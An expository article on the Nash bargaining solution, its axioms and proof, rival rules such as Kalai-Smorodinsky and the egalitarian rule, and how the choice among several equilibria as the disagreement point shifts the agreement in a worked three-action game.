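# The Nash bargaining solution in games with many equilibria, and how programs that read each other's code could choose an agreement

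## Games, payoffs and the choice among agreements

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule in game theory for choosing one of the agreements that two parties could reach. The mathematician John Nash published it in 1950, with cases in mind such as an employer facing a labour union or two states negotiating over trade. The rule's inputs are the payoffs the parties could obtain together and the payoff each would receive if they failed to agree. It selects the agreement that gives the largest product of the two parties' gains, where each party's gain is measured against what it would receive without an agreement.

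It is often hard to say what each player would receive if talks failed. That depends on what both players would then do, and a game may have several stable patterns of play with different payoffs. The choice of which pattern to treat as the outcome of failure can change the agreement. This difficulty matters most when the players can enforce whatever they agree on, as programs that read each other's source code can in theory do, because almost any agreement is then possible.

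### Utility and its arbitrary units

A payoff in game theory is a utility, a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome. Theorists obtain these numbers from choices between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To learn how much better Bangkok is than Amsterdam, we offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the lottery seems exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, and we give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. This equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences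 over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if to maximise expected utility.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff instead, Bangkok would get 4, and the new numbers would describe the same preferences. In general, if u is a utility function for a person, so is au + b, for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

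So one player's units can't be compared with another's. Two people might give identical answers to every question about the holidays, while Cardiff is a dream come true for one and, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the best of a bad lot" for the other. We need a further assumption to claim that a deal gives one of them more than the other. Money can provide a common unit in a limited sense. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) notes that the money value of a good can stand in for its utility when utility rises roughly in line with money over the amounts at stake. If this holds for both players and they can pay each other, they can transfer payoff one for one, which game theorists call transferable utility. This sets a rate of exchange, but it doesn't establish whether a dollar matters as much to a rich player as to a poor one.

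### A game with three equilibria

The following game will serve as an example throughout. Two players each choose A, B or C at the same time. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 3, 1 | 0, −1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays C** | 0, 8 | 0, 8 | 4, 4 |

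A and B are two ways of coordinating. Player 1 prefers that both choose A, player 2 prefers that both choose B, and both do badly if one chooses A and the other chooses B. C is a generous action. A player who chooses C against A or B gets nothing and gives the other player 8. If both choose C, each gets 4.

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives the standard prediction for players who act separately, which is a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best available reply to the others' strategies. Strategies may be mixed, meaning that a player picks among actions with chosen probabilities. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed.

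No equilibrium of this game involves C, because each player has a mix of A and B that does better than C whatever the other player does, and so dominates it. If player 1 tosses a fair coin between A and B, he expects 1.5 when player 2 plays A, 0.5 when she plays B and 8 when she plays C, whereas C would give him 0, 0 and 4. A fair coin is not quite enough for player 2, because the mismatch at (A,B) gives her −1. If she instead plays A with probability 3/4 and B otherwise, she expects 0.5, 0.75 and 8 against player 1's A, B and C, whereas C would again give her 0, 0 and 4.

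With C eliminated, the game has two pure equilibria, (A,A) with payoffs (3,1) and (B,B) with payoffs (1,3), since neither player gains by switching alone from either. The third equilibrium is mixed. Suppose player 2 plays A with probability q. Player 1 then expects 3q from A and 1 − q from B. He is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which happens at q = 1/4 and gives him 0.75. Now suppose player 1 plays A with probability p. Player 2 expects p from A and −p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 4p from B. These are equal at p = 3/5, which gives her 0.6. The mixed equilibrium is therefore p = 3/5 and q = 1/4, with payoffs (0.75, 0.6). Both players do worse here than in either pure equilibrium because they choose different actions with probability 11/20.

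When a game has several equilibria, it is harder to advise the players. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, any pair of equilibrium strategies, one for each player, is itself an equilibrium. Farina (2024) points out in *Setting and equilibria* that each player can therefore plan alone. The running game lacks this property. If player 1 aims at (A,A) while player 2 aims at (B,B), they get (0,−1), the worst cell in the table. Nash called games of this kind unsolvable. One of his examples had a mixed equilibrium and two equilibria in pure actions, with payoffs (1,2) and (2,1), and he remarked that in empirical tests people tended towards the first of these. He did not explain why, but the actions that lead there also lose least in a mismatch (−1 for each player, against −4). The running game offers a weaker hint, because player 1 does equally badly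 in a mismatch whichever action he took, and only player 2 has this kind of reason to lean towards A.

### Minimax levels and shared lotteries

A player's minimax level is the lowest expected payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. To minimize player 1's payoff, player 2 should never play C, which would give him 8. If she plays A with probability q, his best response earns him the larger of 3q and 1 − q. This payoff is lowest at q = 1/4, where it is 0.75. By the same reasoning, player 2's minimax level is 0.6, which she gets when player 1 plays A with probability 3/5. These minimax levels equal the players' payoffs in the mixed equilibrium.

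That coincidence makes the mixed equilibrium look fragile. Player 1 can also guarantee himself the minimax level whatever player 2 does. This follows from applying von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Farina states for zero-sum games, to a game in which player 2 tries only to minimize player 1's payoff. If he plays A with probability 1/4, his expected payoff is 0.75 against either A or B and 8 against C. In the mixed equilibrium he plays A with probability 3/5 and expects no more than 0.75, but he risks getting only 0.4 if player 2 switches to B, which she could do without lowering her own payoff.

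Players can do better with a shared source of chance. If they toss a coin that both can see, and play (A,A) on heads and (B,B) on tails, each has an expected payoff of 2 and neither gains by ignoring the coin. If each tossed a private coin instead, they would often choose different actions, and their expected payoffs would be only (1, 0.75). The public coin is a simple case of a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A correlated equilibrium is a lottery over joint actions, with private recommendations, from which no player gains by departing. Farina describes the lottery as the work of a trusted mediator. Everyone knows the probabilities, but each player sees only the action recommended to them, and the mediator cannot make anyone follow it. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. The idea does not require a real mediator. Forges and Ray (2024) recount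 that Aumann argued in 1987 for interpreting it through players who each maximise expected utility given what they privately know about the state of the world, a foundation that does not rest on Nash equilibrium.

No correlated equilibrium of the running game recommends C, because a player told to play C would do better by switching to the mixture that dominates it, whatever the other player was told. When both players use only A and B, their payoffs add up to at most 4, and the fair coin reaches that total.

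### What the players could reach together

The feasible set is the collection of all pairs of expected payoffs that the players can reach by acting together, even if one of them would want to deviate. It includes pairs reached by shared lotteries, where these are available. Such lotteries make the set convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points lies inside it. Nash gave the reason in 1950. If the players can reach the payoff pairs x and y, they can also agree to a lottery that selects the plan that yields x with probability t and the plan that yields y with probability 1 − t. Because expected utility weights each prize by its probability, the lottery yields tx + (1 − t)y, which covers the whole segment from y to x as t runs from 0 to 1.

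In the running game, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (8,0), (0,8) and (0,−1). The other cells of the table lie inside it or on its edges. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible points where no player can gain without another losing. In this game it is the edge from (8,0) to (0,8), where the two payoffs sum to 8. All the equilibria lie well below this edge.

Only cells in which somebody plays C have payoffs that sum to 8. A lottery that put any weight on another cell would fall short of the line, so the players reach the frontier only by playing C, the action that a player acting alone never has reason to choose. (They can manage without a shared lottery on this stretch. If player 2 plays C and player 1 mixes between A and C, their payoffs cover the line from (8,0) to (4,4), and the other half works the same way with the roles exchanged.)

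Whether (4,4) looks like the obvious agreement, equal and in the middle, depends on the units. Multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by ten turns it into (4,40) without changing her preferences. Maximising the total payoff also depends on the units. In the original units every point on the frontier has the same total, but in the new units the total is largest at (0,80), so the rule would give everything to player 2 just because of how her utilities were written down. The same outcomes remain on the frontier after the change, and the equilibria stay the same. The payoffs on the frontier sum to 8 only in the original units, so that sum is not a measure of welfare.

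A natural way to narrow the choice is to specify the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs that the players receive if they reach no agreement. Neither should accept less than that. In his 1950 paper, Nash considered only situations in which neither party can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent, so "no cooperation" has a definite meaning, and he set both utilities to zero there. In the running game, either player's action changes what the other receives, and "no cooperation" could mean any of the three equilibria. If it means (A,A), player 1 already has 3 and player 2 has 1, and the frontier points that leave neither worse off give player 1 between 3 and 7. If it means (B,B), those points give player 1 between 1 and 5. If it means the mixed equilibrium, they cover almost the whole line, giving player 1 between 0.75 and 7.4. An offer of (6,2) therefore improves on (A,A)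 for both players, but compared with (B,B), player 2 would lose a third of her payoff.

So the first question is which point on the frontier the players should choose, and it cannot be separated from what counts as disagreement.

Even if the players settle on an agreement, one of them may gain by breaking it. If they agree on (C,C), either can switch to A and get 8 instead of 4. The other cells on the frontier have the same problem. At (A,C), for instance, player 2 gets 0 but could get 1 by playing A. Nash dealt with this in 1951 by including enforcement in his definition of a cooperative game, in which the players can communicate and form coalitions, and an umpire enforces what they agree. Most players have no umpire and must find a substitute, such as a contract, the prospect of meeting again, or the ability to inspect each other's code.

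Economists have tended to study the two questions with separate models. According to *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* (Wolitzky, 2024), they use models of repeated games to study when and how players can cooperate to obtain a larger joint surplus, and models of bargaining mainly to study how players divide it and whether the struggle for a larger share wastes some of it. Both questions arise in the running game. Its players could get twice the combined payoff of their best equilibrium if something bound them to C and they could agree on who gets what.

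## Nash's axioms and why they single out one point

Suppose that something binds the players to whatever they agree, so that they only have to choose the agreement. In 1950, Nash listed conditions that a reasonable rule for making this choice should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them. A rule takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and returns one feasible point. Nash assumed that the feasible set is convex and compact. A compact set is bounded and includes its edge. If player 1 could get anything short of 8 but never 8 itself, every agreement would leave a slightly better one available. He also assumed that some feasible point gives both players more than the disagreement point does.

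Nash also idealised the players, assuming that they are highly rational, know each other's preferences in full and have equal bargaining skill. He offered his rule as a prediction of how much satisfaction such players should expect from the chance to bargain. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, also describes a normative reading, in which an arbitrator uses the rule to decide what to recommend. Some of the conditions are easier to defend on one reading than on the other.

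### The four axioms

In their modern form, the conditions are:

- Pareto efficiency. The rule picks a point on the Pareto frontier. This excludes agreements that leave a gain unused, such as sharing half of the surplus and discarding the rest.
- Symmetry. If swapping the two players' payoffs leaves both the feasible set and the disagreement point unchanged, the rule gives the players equal payoffs. This excludes favouring a player by name, for instance by always giving player 1 the entire gain.
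- Invariance to rescaling. If we replace a player's utility u by au + b, with a positive, the rule picks the same outcome as before and only the numbers describing it change. This excludes maximising the total payoff. It also excludes equalising the players' gains, since whether two gains are equal depends on the units.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If some outcomes stop being feasible, but the point that the rule picked is still available and the disagreement point is the same, the rule picks that point again. This excludes making the agreement depend on the best payoff each player could have hoped for.

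Nash numbered only three of these as assumptions about the solution. Invariance was part of his set-up, because he treated the units of each player's utility function as arbitrary. His efficiency condition was slightly weaker than the modern one, since it excluded only points that some other feasible point beats for both players. Kıbrıs uses the more neutral name "contraction independence" for the last axiom, because its critics deny that the removed outcomes were irrelevant.

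### The proof

Nash proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. If x and y are the two players' gains over the disagreement point, the Nash product is xy. The rule picks the point with the largest Nash product among the feasible points where neither gain is negative.

The first step is to show that the product of the players' gains is largest at only one point. A maximum exists because the product is continuous and the feasible set is compact, and it is positive because some feasible point gives both players a gain. Suppose two different points, (x, y) and (x′, y′), both had the largest product P. One of them must give player 1 more and player 2 less than the other. Their midpoint is also feasible because the set is convex, and its product is P − (x − x′)(y − y′)/4. The two differences have opposite signs, so this product is larger than P, a contradiction. For instance, gains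 of (2,8) and (8,2) both have the product 16, but their midpoint (5,5) has the product 25. If the set were not convex, the midpoint might not be feasible, and several points could share the largest product.

Next we change units by subtracting each player's disagreement payoff and dividing each player's gains by that player's gain at the winning point. This moves the disagreement point to (0,0) and the winning point to (1,1). Every product of gains is divided by the same number, so (1,1) still has the largest product. By the invariance axiom, a rule that picks (1,1) in the new units must have picked the winning point in the old ones.

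In these units, no feasible point lies above the line x + y = 2. Suppose that (a, b) were feasible with a + b > 2. By convexity, the players could also reach the point a small fraction t of the way from (1, 1) to (a, b). The product of its coordinates is 1 + t(a + b − 2) + t²(a − 1)(b − 1). For small enough t, the positive middle term outweighs the last term, so the product exceeds 1, which contradicts the fact that 1 is the largest feasible product.

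Because the feasible set is bounded, it fits inside a large square that has one side along the line x + y = 2 and is symmetric about the diagonal x = y. If every point of the square were feasible, symmetry would require the rule to pick a point on the diagonal. Efficiency would then leave only (1,1), which is better for both players than any other point of the square on the diagonal. The real feasible set is the square with some outcomes removed, and it still contains (1,1), so independence requires the rule to pick (1,1) there too.

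We still have to check that the Nash rule satisfies the axioms, since otherwise no rule would. The rule is efficient because a point that gave one player more and the other no less would have a larger product. In a symmetric problem, the mirror image of the point with the largest product has the same product. Only one point has the largest product, so it must lie on the diagonal. Rescaling a player's payoffs multiplies every product by the same constant, so the rule still chooses the same outcome. A point with the largest product in a set also has the largest product in any subset that contains that point.

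In the original units, the line x + y = 2 means that any move away from the Nash point that raises one player's gain by some percentage lowers the other's by at least as large a percentage. In Nash's barter example, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each man's utility for a bundle is the sum of his utilities for the goods in it. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades everything except the box for the pen, the toy and the knife, which gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Bill hands over the ball although it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. If he kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, so Bill's gain would rise by a sixth and Jack's would fall by a fifth. A rule that maximised the total gain would leave the ball with Bill, but that result depends on the units of utility, which Nash called arbitrary.

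If the two players can transfer utility with money, they make whatever trade creates the most total profit and then use a payment to divide it equally.

### Unequal bargaining power

If the symmetry axiom is dropped, the others allow a family of rules. For two players, each rule maximises x^p × y^(1 − p), where p is a number between 0 and 1. Kıbrıs interprets p as player 1's bargaining power. Setting p = 1/2 gives the ordinary Nash rule.

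Suppose the players in the running game get (0,0) if they fail to agree. The outcomes where neither loses then form a triangle under the frontier x + y = 8. The weighted product is largest where player 1 gets 8p, so equal weights give (4,4) and p = 3/4 gives (6,2). Without symmetry, the other three axioms thus permit any division of this surplus, but a rule that picks (6,2) here must use p = 3/4 in every other problem. This follows from repeating the proof with (3/4, 1/4) in place of (1,1) and the line x + y = 1 in place of x + y = 2. The feasible set doesn't determine the right value of p, so anyone who uses a weighted rule needs other evidence about who is the stronger bargainer.

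### Do the lost outcomes matter?

Independence is the most disputed of the axioms. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that violates it. Their rule gives each player the same fraction of that player's maximum gain, and makes the fraction as large as possible. A player's maximum gain is the most they could gain from an agreement that leaves the other player no worse off than having no agreement.

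With disagreement at (0,0) and the frontier x + y = 8, each player could get at most 8, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks (4,4), as Nash's does. If we remove every outcome that gives player 2 more than 4, the frontier runs only from (4,4) to (8,0). Nash's rule still picks (4,4), as independence requires. Player 1's best is still 8, but player 2's has fallen to 4, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now gives player 1 twice as much as player 2. It picks (16/3, 8/3), where each player gets two thirds of their best possible gain.

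Nash defended his axiom by imagining that the players negotiate in two stages. If both consider (4,4) fair when every outcome is available, they should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the other outcomes. They then face the smaller problem. It would be odd for player 2 to lose a third of her payoff because she gave up outcomes that neither player was going to choose.

The case for the other rule is that player 2 could have asked for more when those outcomes were available. In the smaller problem, (4,4) gives her the most she can get but gives player 1 only half of his maximum, so he might ask why only he has to compromise. But the maxima are an awkward basis for a claim, because player 1 reaches his at (8,0), which gives player 2 no reason to agree. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which studies how agents who cannot communicate might settle on a compromise,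 Treutlein (2023) objects to the underlying idea of fairness. In his view, splitting gains equally makes sense only where the players have a common currency, and bargainers with arbitrary utility functions have none.

A stronger objection to Nash's rule is that a player can lose when the players' opportunities improve. Suppose the point (7,3) is added to the smaller problem, together with the lotteries it makes possible. Whatever player 1 receives, player 2 can now receive at least as much as before, and often more. Yet Nash's rule moves from (4,4) to (7,3), because the product rises from 16 to 21, and player 2 gets less. Kalai and Smorodinsky pointed out that such cases are easy to construct. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) gives one in which a larger feasible set moves the Nash point from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65). Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence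 with a monotonicity axiom, under which a player must not lose from an expansion of this kind. Their rule moves from (16/3, 8/3) to (6.4, 3.2), so both players gain from the new point.

Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, calls a rule standard if it satisfies symmetry, invariance and the weak form of efficiency. Nash's rule is the only standard rule that satisfies independence, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is the only one that satisfies monotonicity, so no standard rule satisfies both.

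Experiments might favour one rule as a prediction of what people choose. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) mentions some evidence, from work by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello, that people prefer something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome. The paper also notes that Nash's rule tends to react more strongly when one player has an advantage. Adding the point (7,3) shows how this can happen. It doesn't change either player's maximum, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule keeps the payoffs in a ratio of two to one, while Nash's rule moves from an equal split to a ratio of more than two to one.

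The Nash point can also be derived without the independence axiom. Treutlein favours a condition that Terje Lensberg proposed in 1988 for problems with varying numbers of players. Suppose several players have reached an agreement, and some keep their payoffs while the rest renegotiate over what is left. Lensberg's condition requires that the rest end up with the same payoffs as before. Together with efficiency, invariance and equal treatment of the players, this condition yields the Nash rule. Someone who doubts the independence axiom could therefore still accept the rule.

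### Is the efficiency axiom needed?

Few theorists object to efficiency as advice, since an arbitrator has no reason to leave a gain unused. It is more doubtful as a prediction, because strikes and lawsuits happen and hurt both sides. Nash excluded them from his model by assuming that each player knows the other's preferences.

The theorem hardly needs the efficiency axiom. *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014) recounts that Alvin Roth, in 1977, replaced efficiency with the condition that both players end up strictly better off than at the disagreement point, and still obtained Nash's rule. The running game shows why. Suppose a rule wastefully picked (2,2) in the triangle under x + y = 8. If we halve both players' payoffs, the triangle shrinks to the one under x + y = 4, and by invariance the rule now picks (1,1). But the small triangle lies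 inside the large one and contains (2,2), so by independence the rule should pick (2,2) there, which is a contradiction. The only wasteful choice that avoids the contradiction is (0,0), because rescaling the payoffs doesn't move it. This fits Roth's later result that if we require only that neither player end up worse off than at the disagreement point, the only possible rules are Nash's and the one that always picks the disagreement point.

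### Equal treatment and the coin toss

Nash justified symmetry by the players' equal bargaining skill. Treutlein finds the general idea plausible but notes that symmetry can ignore players' contributions. The feasible set describes what the players can achieve together but not who provides it, so players may have to receive equal payoffs even if one of them supplies much more. This concern is limited with two players, since neither can obtain the surplus without the other, but it is more serious in larger groups, where most members might do better by leaving someone out.

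Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, raises a different objection. Suppose an arbitrator has to give an indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both recommend a fair coin toss over giving the item to either person outright. But an arbitrator who maximises expected utility values the toss at the average of the two outright awards, and so can't strictly prefer it to both.

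Peitler would instead set each person's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at that person's best outcome, and maximise the sum. Economists call this the relative utilitarian rule. It often leaves ties. On the full frontier x + y = 8, every point maximises the sum, but removing the outcomes that give player 2 more than 4 leaves (4,4) as the only maximum. The rule satisfies only weaker forms of symmetry and independence. Other ways of normalising utilities can leave a player worse off than having no agreement. In a game Treutlein describes, the players can have (0,0) without an agreement, but adjusting each player's payoffs for their variance and then maximising the sum leads to (−1,3), so player 1 would do better to refuse. Peitler's rule avoids this by considering only outcomes where neither player does worse than at the disagreement point.

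Most people find the coin toss fairer than an outright award. Peitler replies that they may be thinking of other advantages, such as protection against a biased arbitrator or the comfort the loser takes from a public procedure. To set these aside, he asks us to imagine an arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret. He also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. This is weak evidence, because in most legal disputes one side has the better claim, so the problem was never symmetric. His argument also applies only if the rule is read as advice to an arbitrator. Two bargainers with opposed interests have no single preference that a coin toss could violate, and Nash expected that a fair bargain might be a lottery over who gains.

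### Comparing one player's gain with another's

Invariance keeps the arbitrary units of utility from affecting the agreement. But it also prevents the rule from using comparisons of how much an outcome matters to different people, even when everyone involved thinks they can make those comparisons.

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied rules for people willing to make such comparisons. The simplest is the egalitarian rule, which Rachmilevitch defines as picking the point where the frontier meets the 45-degree line, so that both players gain equally. In the running example it gives (4,4), and it still does after we remove the outcomes above 4 for player 2 and after we then add (7,3). If the players can always throw payoff away, no player loses under this rule when the feasible set grows, because the frontier then meets the 45-degree line at the same point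 or further out. The rule also satisfies independence.

But the egalitarian rule fails invariance. If we multiply player 2's payoffs by ten, the rule gives each player about 7.27, which is 0.73 in player 2's old units, down from 4. The Nash rule would pick the same outcome as before. The egalitarian rule can also waste payoff. If we return to the original payoffs and remove every outcome that gives player 2 more than 3, it picks (3,3), although (5,3) would help player 1 without hurting player 2. The rule is therefore useful only where we have grounds for comparing the two players' gains. We may have them when the payoffs are money and the players have similar incomes, but a table of utilities in a game provides none.

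Even with invariance, the Nash solution depends on how much each player dislikes risk, because utilities are derived from choices between lotteries. Kıbrıs illustrates this with a country that is negotiating its accession to the European Union and must settle a tariff t between 0 and 1 on its imports from the Union. The Union's utility is 1 − t and the country's is t, so the Nash rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the country is more averse to risk and its utility is √t, the tariff falls to 1/3, which benefits the Union. In general, the Nash rule gives a player a better outcome when the opponent is more risk-averse. This is plausible as a prediction, because a risk-averse negotiator has more reason to concede, but it is hard to see why an arbitrator should penalise that negotiator.

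The axioms also assume that only payoffs matter. Two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point receive the same solution, even if one concerns medicine and the other concert tickets. Kıbrıs notes that critics such as John Roemer have objected to this. In *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, de Clippel (2009) restated Nash's axioms in terms of the outcomes themselves and lotteries over them. He found that the theorem then needs an added condition that the agreement doesn't depend on how people feel about unavailable outcomes. Nash's version assumes this implicitly, because a set of feasible payoffs contains no information about those outcomes.

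### Bargaining without utility values

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) requires more than invariance to rescaling: the agreement must stay the same under any change to an agent's utility function that preserves the agent's ranking of the possible decisions. The paper considers a mediator who can learn the direction in which each agent would most like to change the current proposal, but not how much the agent would gain. A person, or a language model bargaining on a person's behalf, may be able to say which of two proposals is better without being able to assign a number to either.

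In an example from Gupta and colleagues, two agents choose a number x between 0 and 1. The first wants it low and has cost x², the second wants it high and has cost (x − 1)², and each has cost 1 if they fail to agree. Both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule pick 1/2. If the first agent's cost is x⁴ instead, it still ranks the numbers the same way, but the Nash rule picks about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule about 0.62. A mediator who knows only which direction each agent prefers can't tell the two problems apart, so it must give the same answer to both. Gupta and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that no such mediator can always find either solution.

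The alternative procedure moves the proposal step by step in the agents' preferred directions, and gives more weight to an agent whose favourite decision is further away. In the example, the first agent pulls downwards with weight x and the second pulls upwards with weight 1 − x, so they balance at 1/2 whichever cost function the first agent has. With equal weights, the pulls would cancel everywhere and the proposal would never leave its starting point. The procedure treats the agents symmetrically, and it satisfies independence if it can come to rest at only one point. In a simulation with ten agents choosing their positions on a plane, squaring the costs of half the agents skewed the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky outcomes in favour of those agents, while the new procedure still gave a balanced result.

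Whether this is an improvement depends on what the costs represent. If they came from choices between lotteries, an agent with cost x⁴ accepts different gambles from one with cost x², and the Nash rule is right to treat them differently. If they are only an attempt to express a ranking, changing x² to x⁴ means nothing, and a rule that ignores the change is safer. But the new procedure relies on distances between decisions, which also depend on how the decisions are measured. A mediator who recorded x² instead of x would place the halfway point at about x = 0.71.

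## When the fallback is one of several equilibria

In a 2010 online discussion of decision theory, one participant suggested that two agents could use the Nash bargaining solution to choose a joint plan. Another asked how they should set the disagreement point if the game has several non-cooperative equilibria. The reply cited a 1953 paper by Nash in which the players choose threats before they bargain. But a threat need not be part of any equilibrium, so this doesn't settle which equilibrium should be the disagreement point if failed talks would end in one.

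The running game shows how much depends on this. Along its frontier, x + y = 8, one player's loss is the other's equal gain, so Nash's rule gives each player their disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus. From a disagreement point (a, b), the agreement is (4 + (a − b)/2, 4 − (a − b)/2). Only the difference between the two disagreement payoffs matters. The points (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) all lead to (4,4), whereas the three equilibria lead to three different agreements:

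| Equilibrium after failed talks | Disagreement point | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | (3, 1) | (5, 3) |
| (B,B) | (1, 3) | (3, 5) |
| Mixed | (0.75, 0.6) | (4.075, 3.925) |

Switching the fallback from one pure equilibrium to the other moves a quarter of the total payoff from one player to the other. So player 1 will claim that failed talks would end in (A,A), and player 2 will claim that they would end in (B,B). If the players reach an agreement, neither claim is tested.

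### Why an equilibrium makes a good fallback

A fallback affects the bargaining only if the players believe they would play it. An equilibrium is credible because each player's action is a best reply to the other's. If talks fail and both players expect (A,A), neither has to act against their own interest to play it. Other fallbacks, as Treutlein notes, assume that a player can commit to a non-equilibrium action. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor imagines that talks sometimes break down. A player who had picked a fallback strategy only to frighten the other side would then regret it, unless it was also a best reply.

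Suppose player 2 has a fourth action, D, which gives both players −5 whatever player 1 does. Any other action is better for her, so D appears in no equilibrium and the table above stays the same. If she could convince player 1 that she would play D if the talks failed, the disagreement point would be (−5,−5) and the agreement would be (4,4), which she prefers to (5,3). But if the talks did fail, carrying out the threat would give her −5.

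A commenter on Diffractor's post objects that this reasoning considers only what a player wants after talks fail. An agent that can commit to a policy in advance should judge the policy by its results, and if a threat always works, the agent never has to carry it out. The case for an equilibrium fallback is therefore strongest for players who can't commit before they bargain.

With more than two players, an equilibrium can also be a poor guide to what players would get if they failed to agree. Treutlein describes a three-player game whose only equilibrium has payoffs (5,5,15). If players 1 and 2 cooperate with each other, they get 8 each and player 3 gets 5. They would reject any agreement that gives player 3 at least 15, because no such agreement also gives both of them 8. Treutlein regards this as a strong argument against using the equilibrium as the disagreement point. His alternative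 gives each player the best payoff they could secure if the others formed whatever groups were worst for that player, provided that each group's choice was Pareto efficient for its members. This lowers player 3's disagreement payoff to 5, but Nash's rule then picks (7,7,11), and players 1 and 2 would still do better on their own. Two-player games avoid this problem because no smaller group can form.

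### Minimax levels

We could avoid choosing among equilibria by using the minimax levels as the fallback, since each player has only one. No equilibrium gives a player less than this level, so it is a natural minimum for what each can claim. In the running game, these levels equal the mixed equilibrium's payoffs, so the agreement is again (4.075, 3.925).

The trouble with minimax levels is that they are calculated as if the opponent cared only about doing harm. If player 2 has the action D, she can hold player 1 to −5, while he still can't hold her below 0.6. The disagreement point becomes (−5, 0.6) and the agreement becomes (1.2, 6.8). She gains 2.875 from having D, even though she would never want to use it.

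The players also cannot reach the point (−5, 0.6), because player 2 gets −5 herself whenever she plays D. In general, the two minimax levels come from separate situations and may not be possible at once. They are in the original game only because they coincide with an equilibrium.

### Averaging over the equilibria

If the players don't know which equilibrium would follow a breakdown, they could use the expected payoffs as the disagreement point. If (A,A) would follow with probability r and (B,B) otherwise, the disagreement point is (1 + 2r, 3 − 2r) and the agreement is (3 + 2r, 5 − 2r). When the two equilibria are equally likely, the agreement is (4,4).

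This turns a dispute about equilibria into a dispute about r. Equal weights depend on how we describe the game. If player 1 had two buttons that both performed A, there would be three pure equilibria, two of which pay (3,1). Equal weights would then put the disagreement point at (7/3, 5/3) and the agreement at about (4.33, 3.67), even though player 1 could do nothing new. Including the mixed equilibrium would also shift the average.

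Even if both players accept the same probabilities, they must decide whether to bargain now, using their expected fallback payoffs, or wait until they know which equilibrium would follow. Several theorists have studied rules for such cases, including Chun and Thomson (1990) in *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points*. Bossert and Peters (1999) explain in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* that one condition in this literature, disagreement point concavity, requires that no player prefer waiting to settling at once.

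In the running game, the timing of the agreement makes no difference. Settling now gives (4,4), and waiting gives (5,3) or (3,5), which also average (4,4). But suppose each unit player 2 gets above 4 takes four units from player 1, so that the frontier runs from (8,0) to (4,4) and then to (0,5). The disagreement point (3,1) still leads to (5,3), but (1,3) now leads to (4,4). Players who wait therefore expect (4.5, 3.5), while players who settle now still get (4,4). Player 1 would rather wait and player 2 would rather settle now, so Nash's rule violates the condition.

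The egalitarian rule, which gives both players equal gains, satisfies this condition. In the same example, waiting under that rule gives an average of (3.7, 3.7), so both players prefer (4,4) now. Other conditions on uncertain disagreement points are compatible with Nash's rule. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) uses several of them to characterise a family of "linear solutions" that contains both the Nash and the egalitarian rule. These conditions restrict how a rule responds to a given uncertainty, but they don't specify the probabilities.

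### Several fallbacks without probabilities

Bossert and Peters consider players who know only that the disagreement point is one of two points. Each player judges a rule by the smaller of the two gains it could give them. A rule fails the test if some other pair of agreements, one for each possible disagreement point, would raise this smaller gain for every player.

Nash's rule fails the test in the example with the bent frontier. Each player gains 2 from (3,1), while player 1 gains 3 and player 2 gains 1 from (1,3). Across the two cases, player 1's smaller gain is therefore 2 and player 2's is 1. If they instead chose (5.2, 2.8) in the first case and (3.8, 4.05) in the second, their smaller gains would rise to 2.2 and 1.05. Bossert and Peters prove that an efficient rule passes the test only if a disagreement point that gives one player a larger gain never gives another player a smaller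 one. The egalitarian rule has this property. If players judged a rule by their larger gain instead, no rule would pass.

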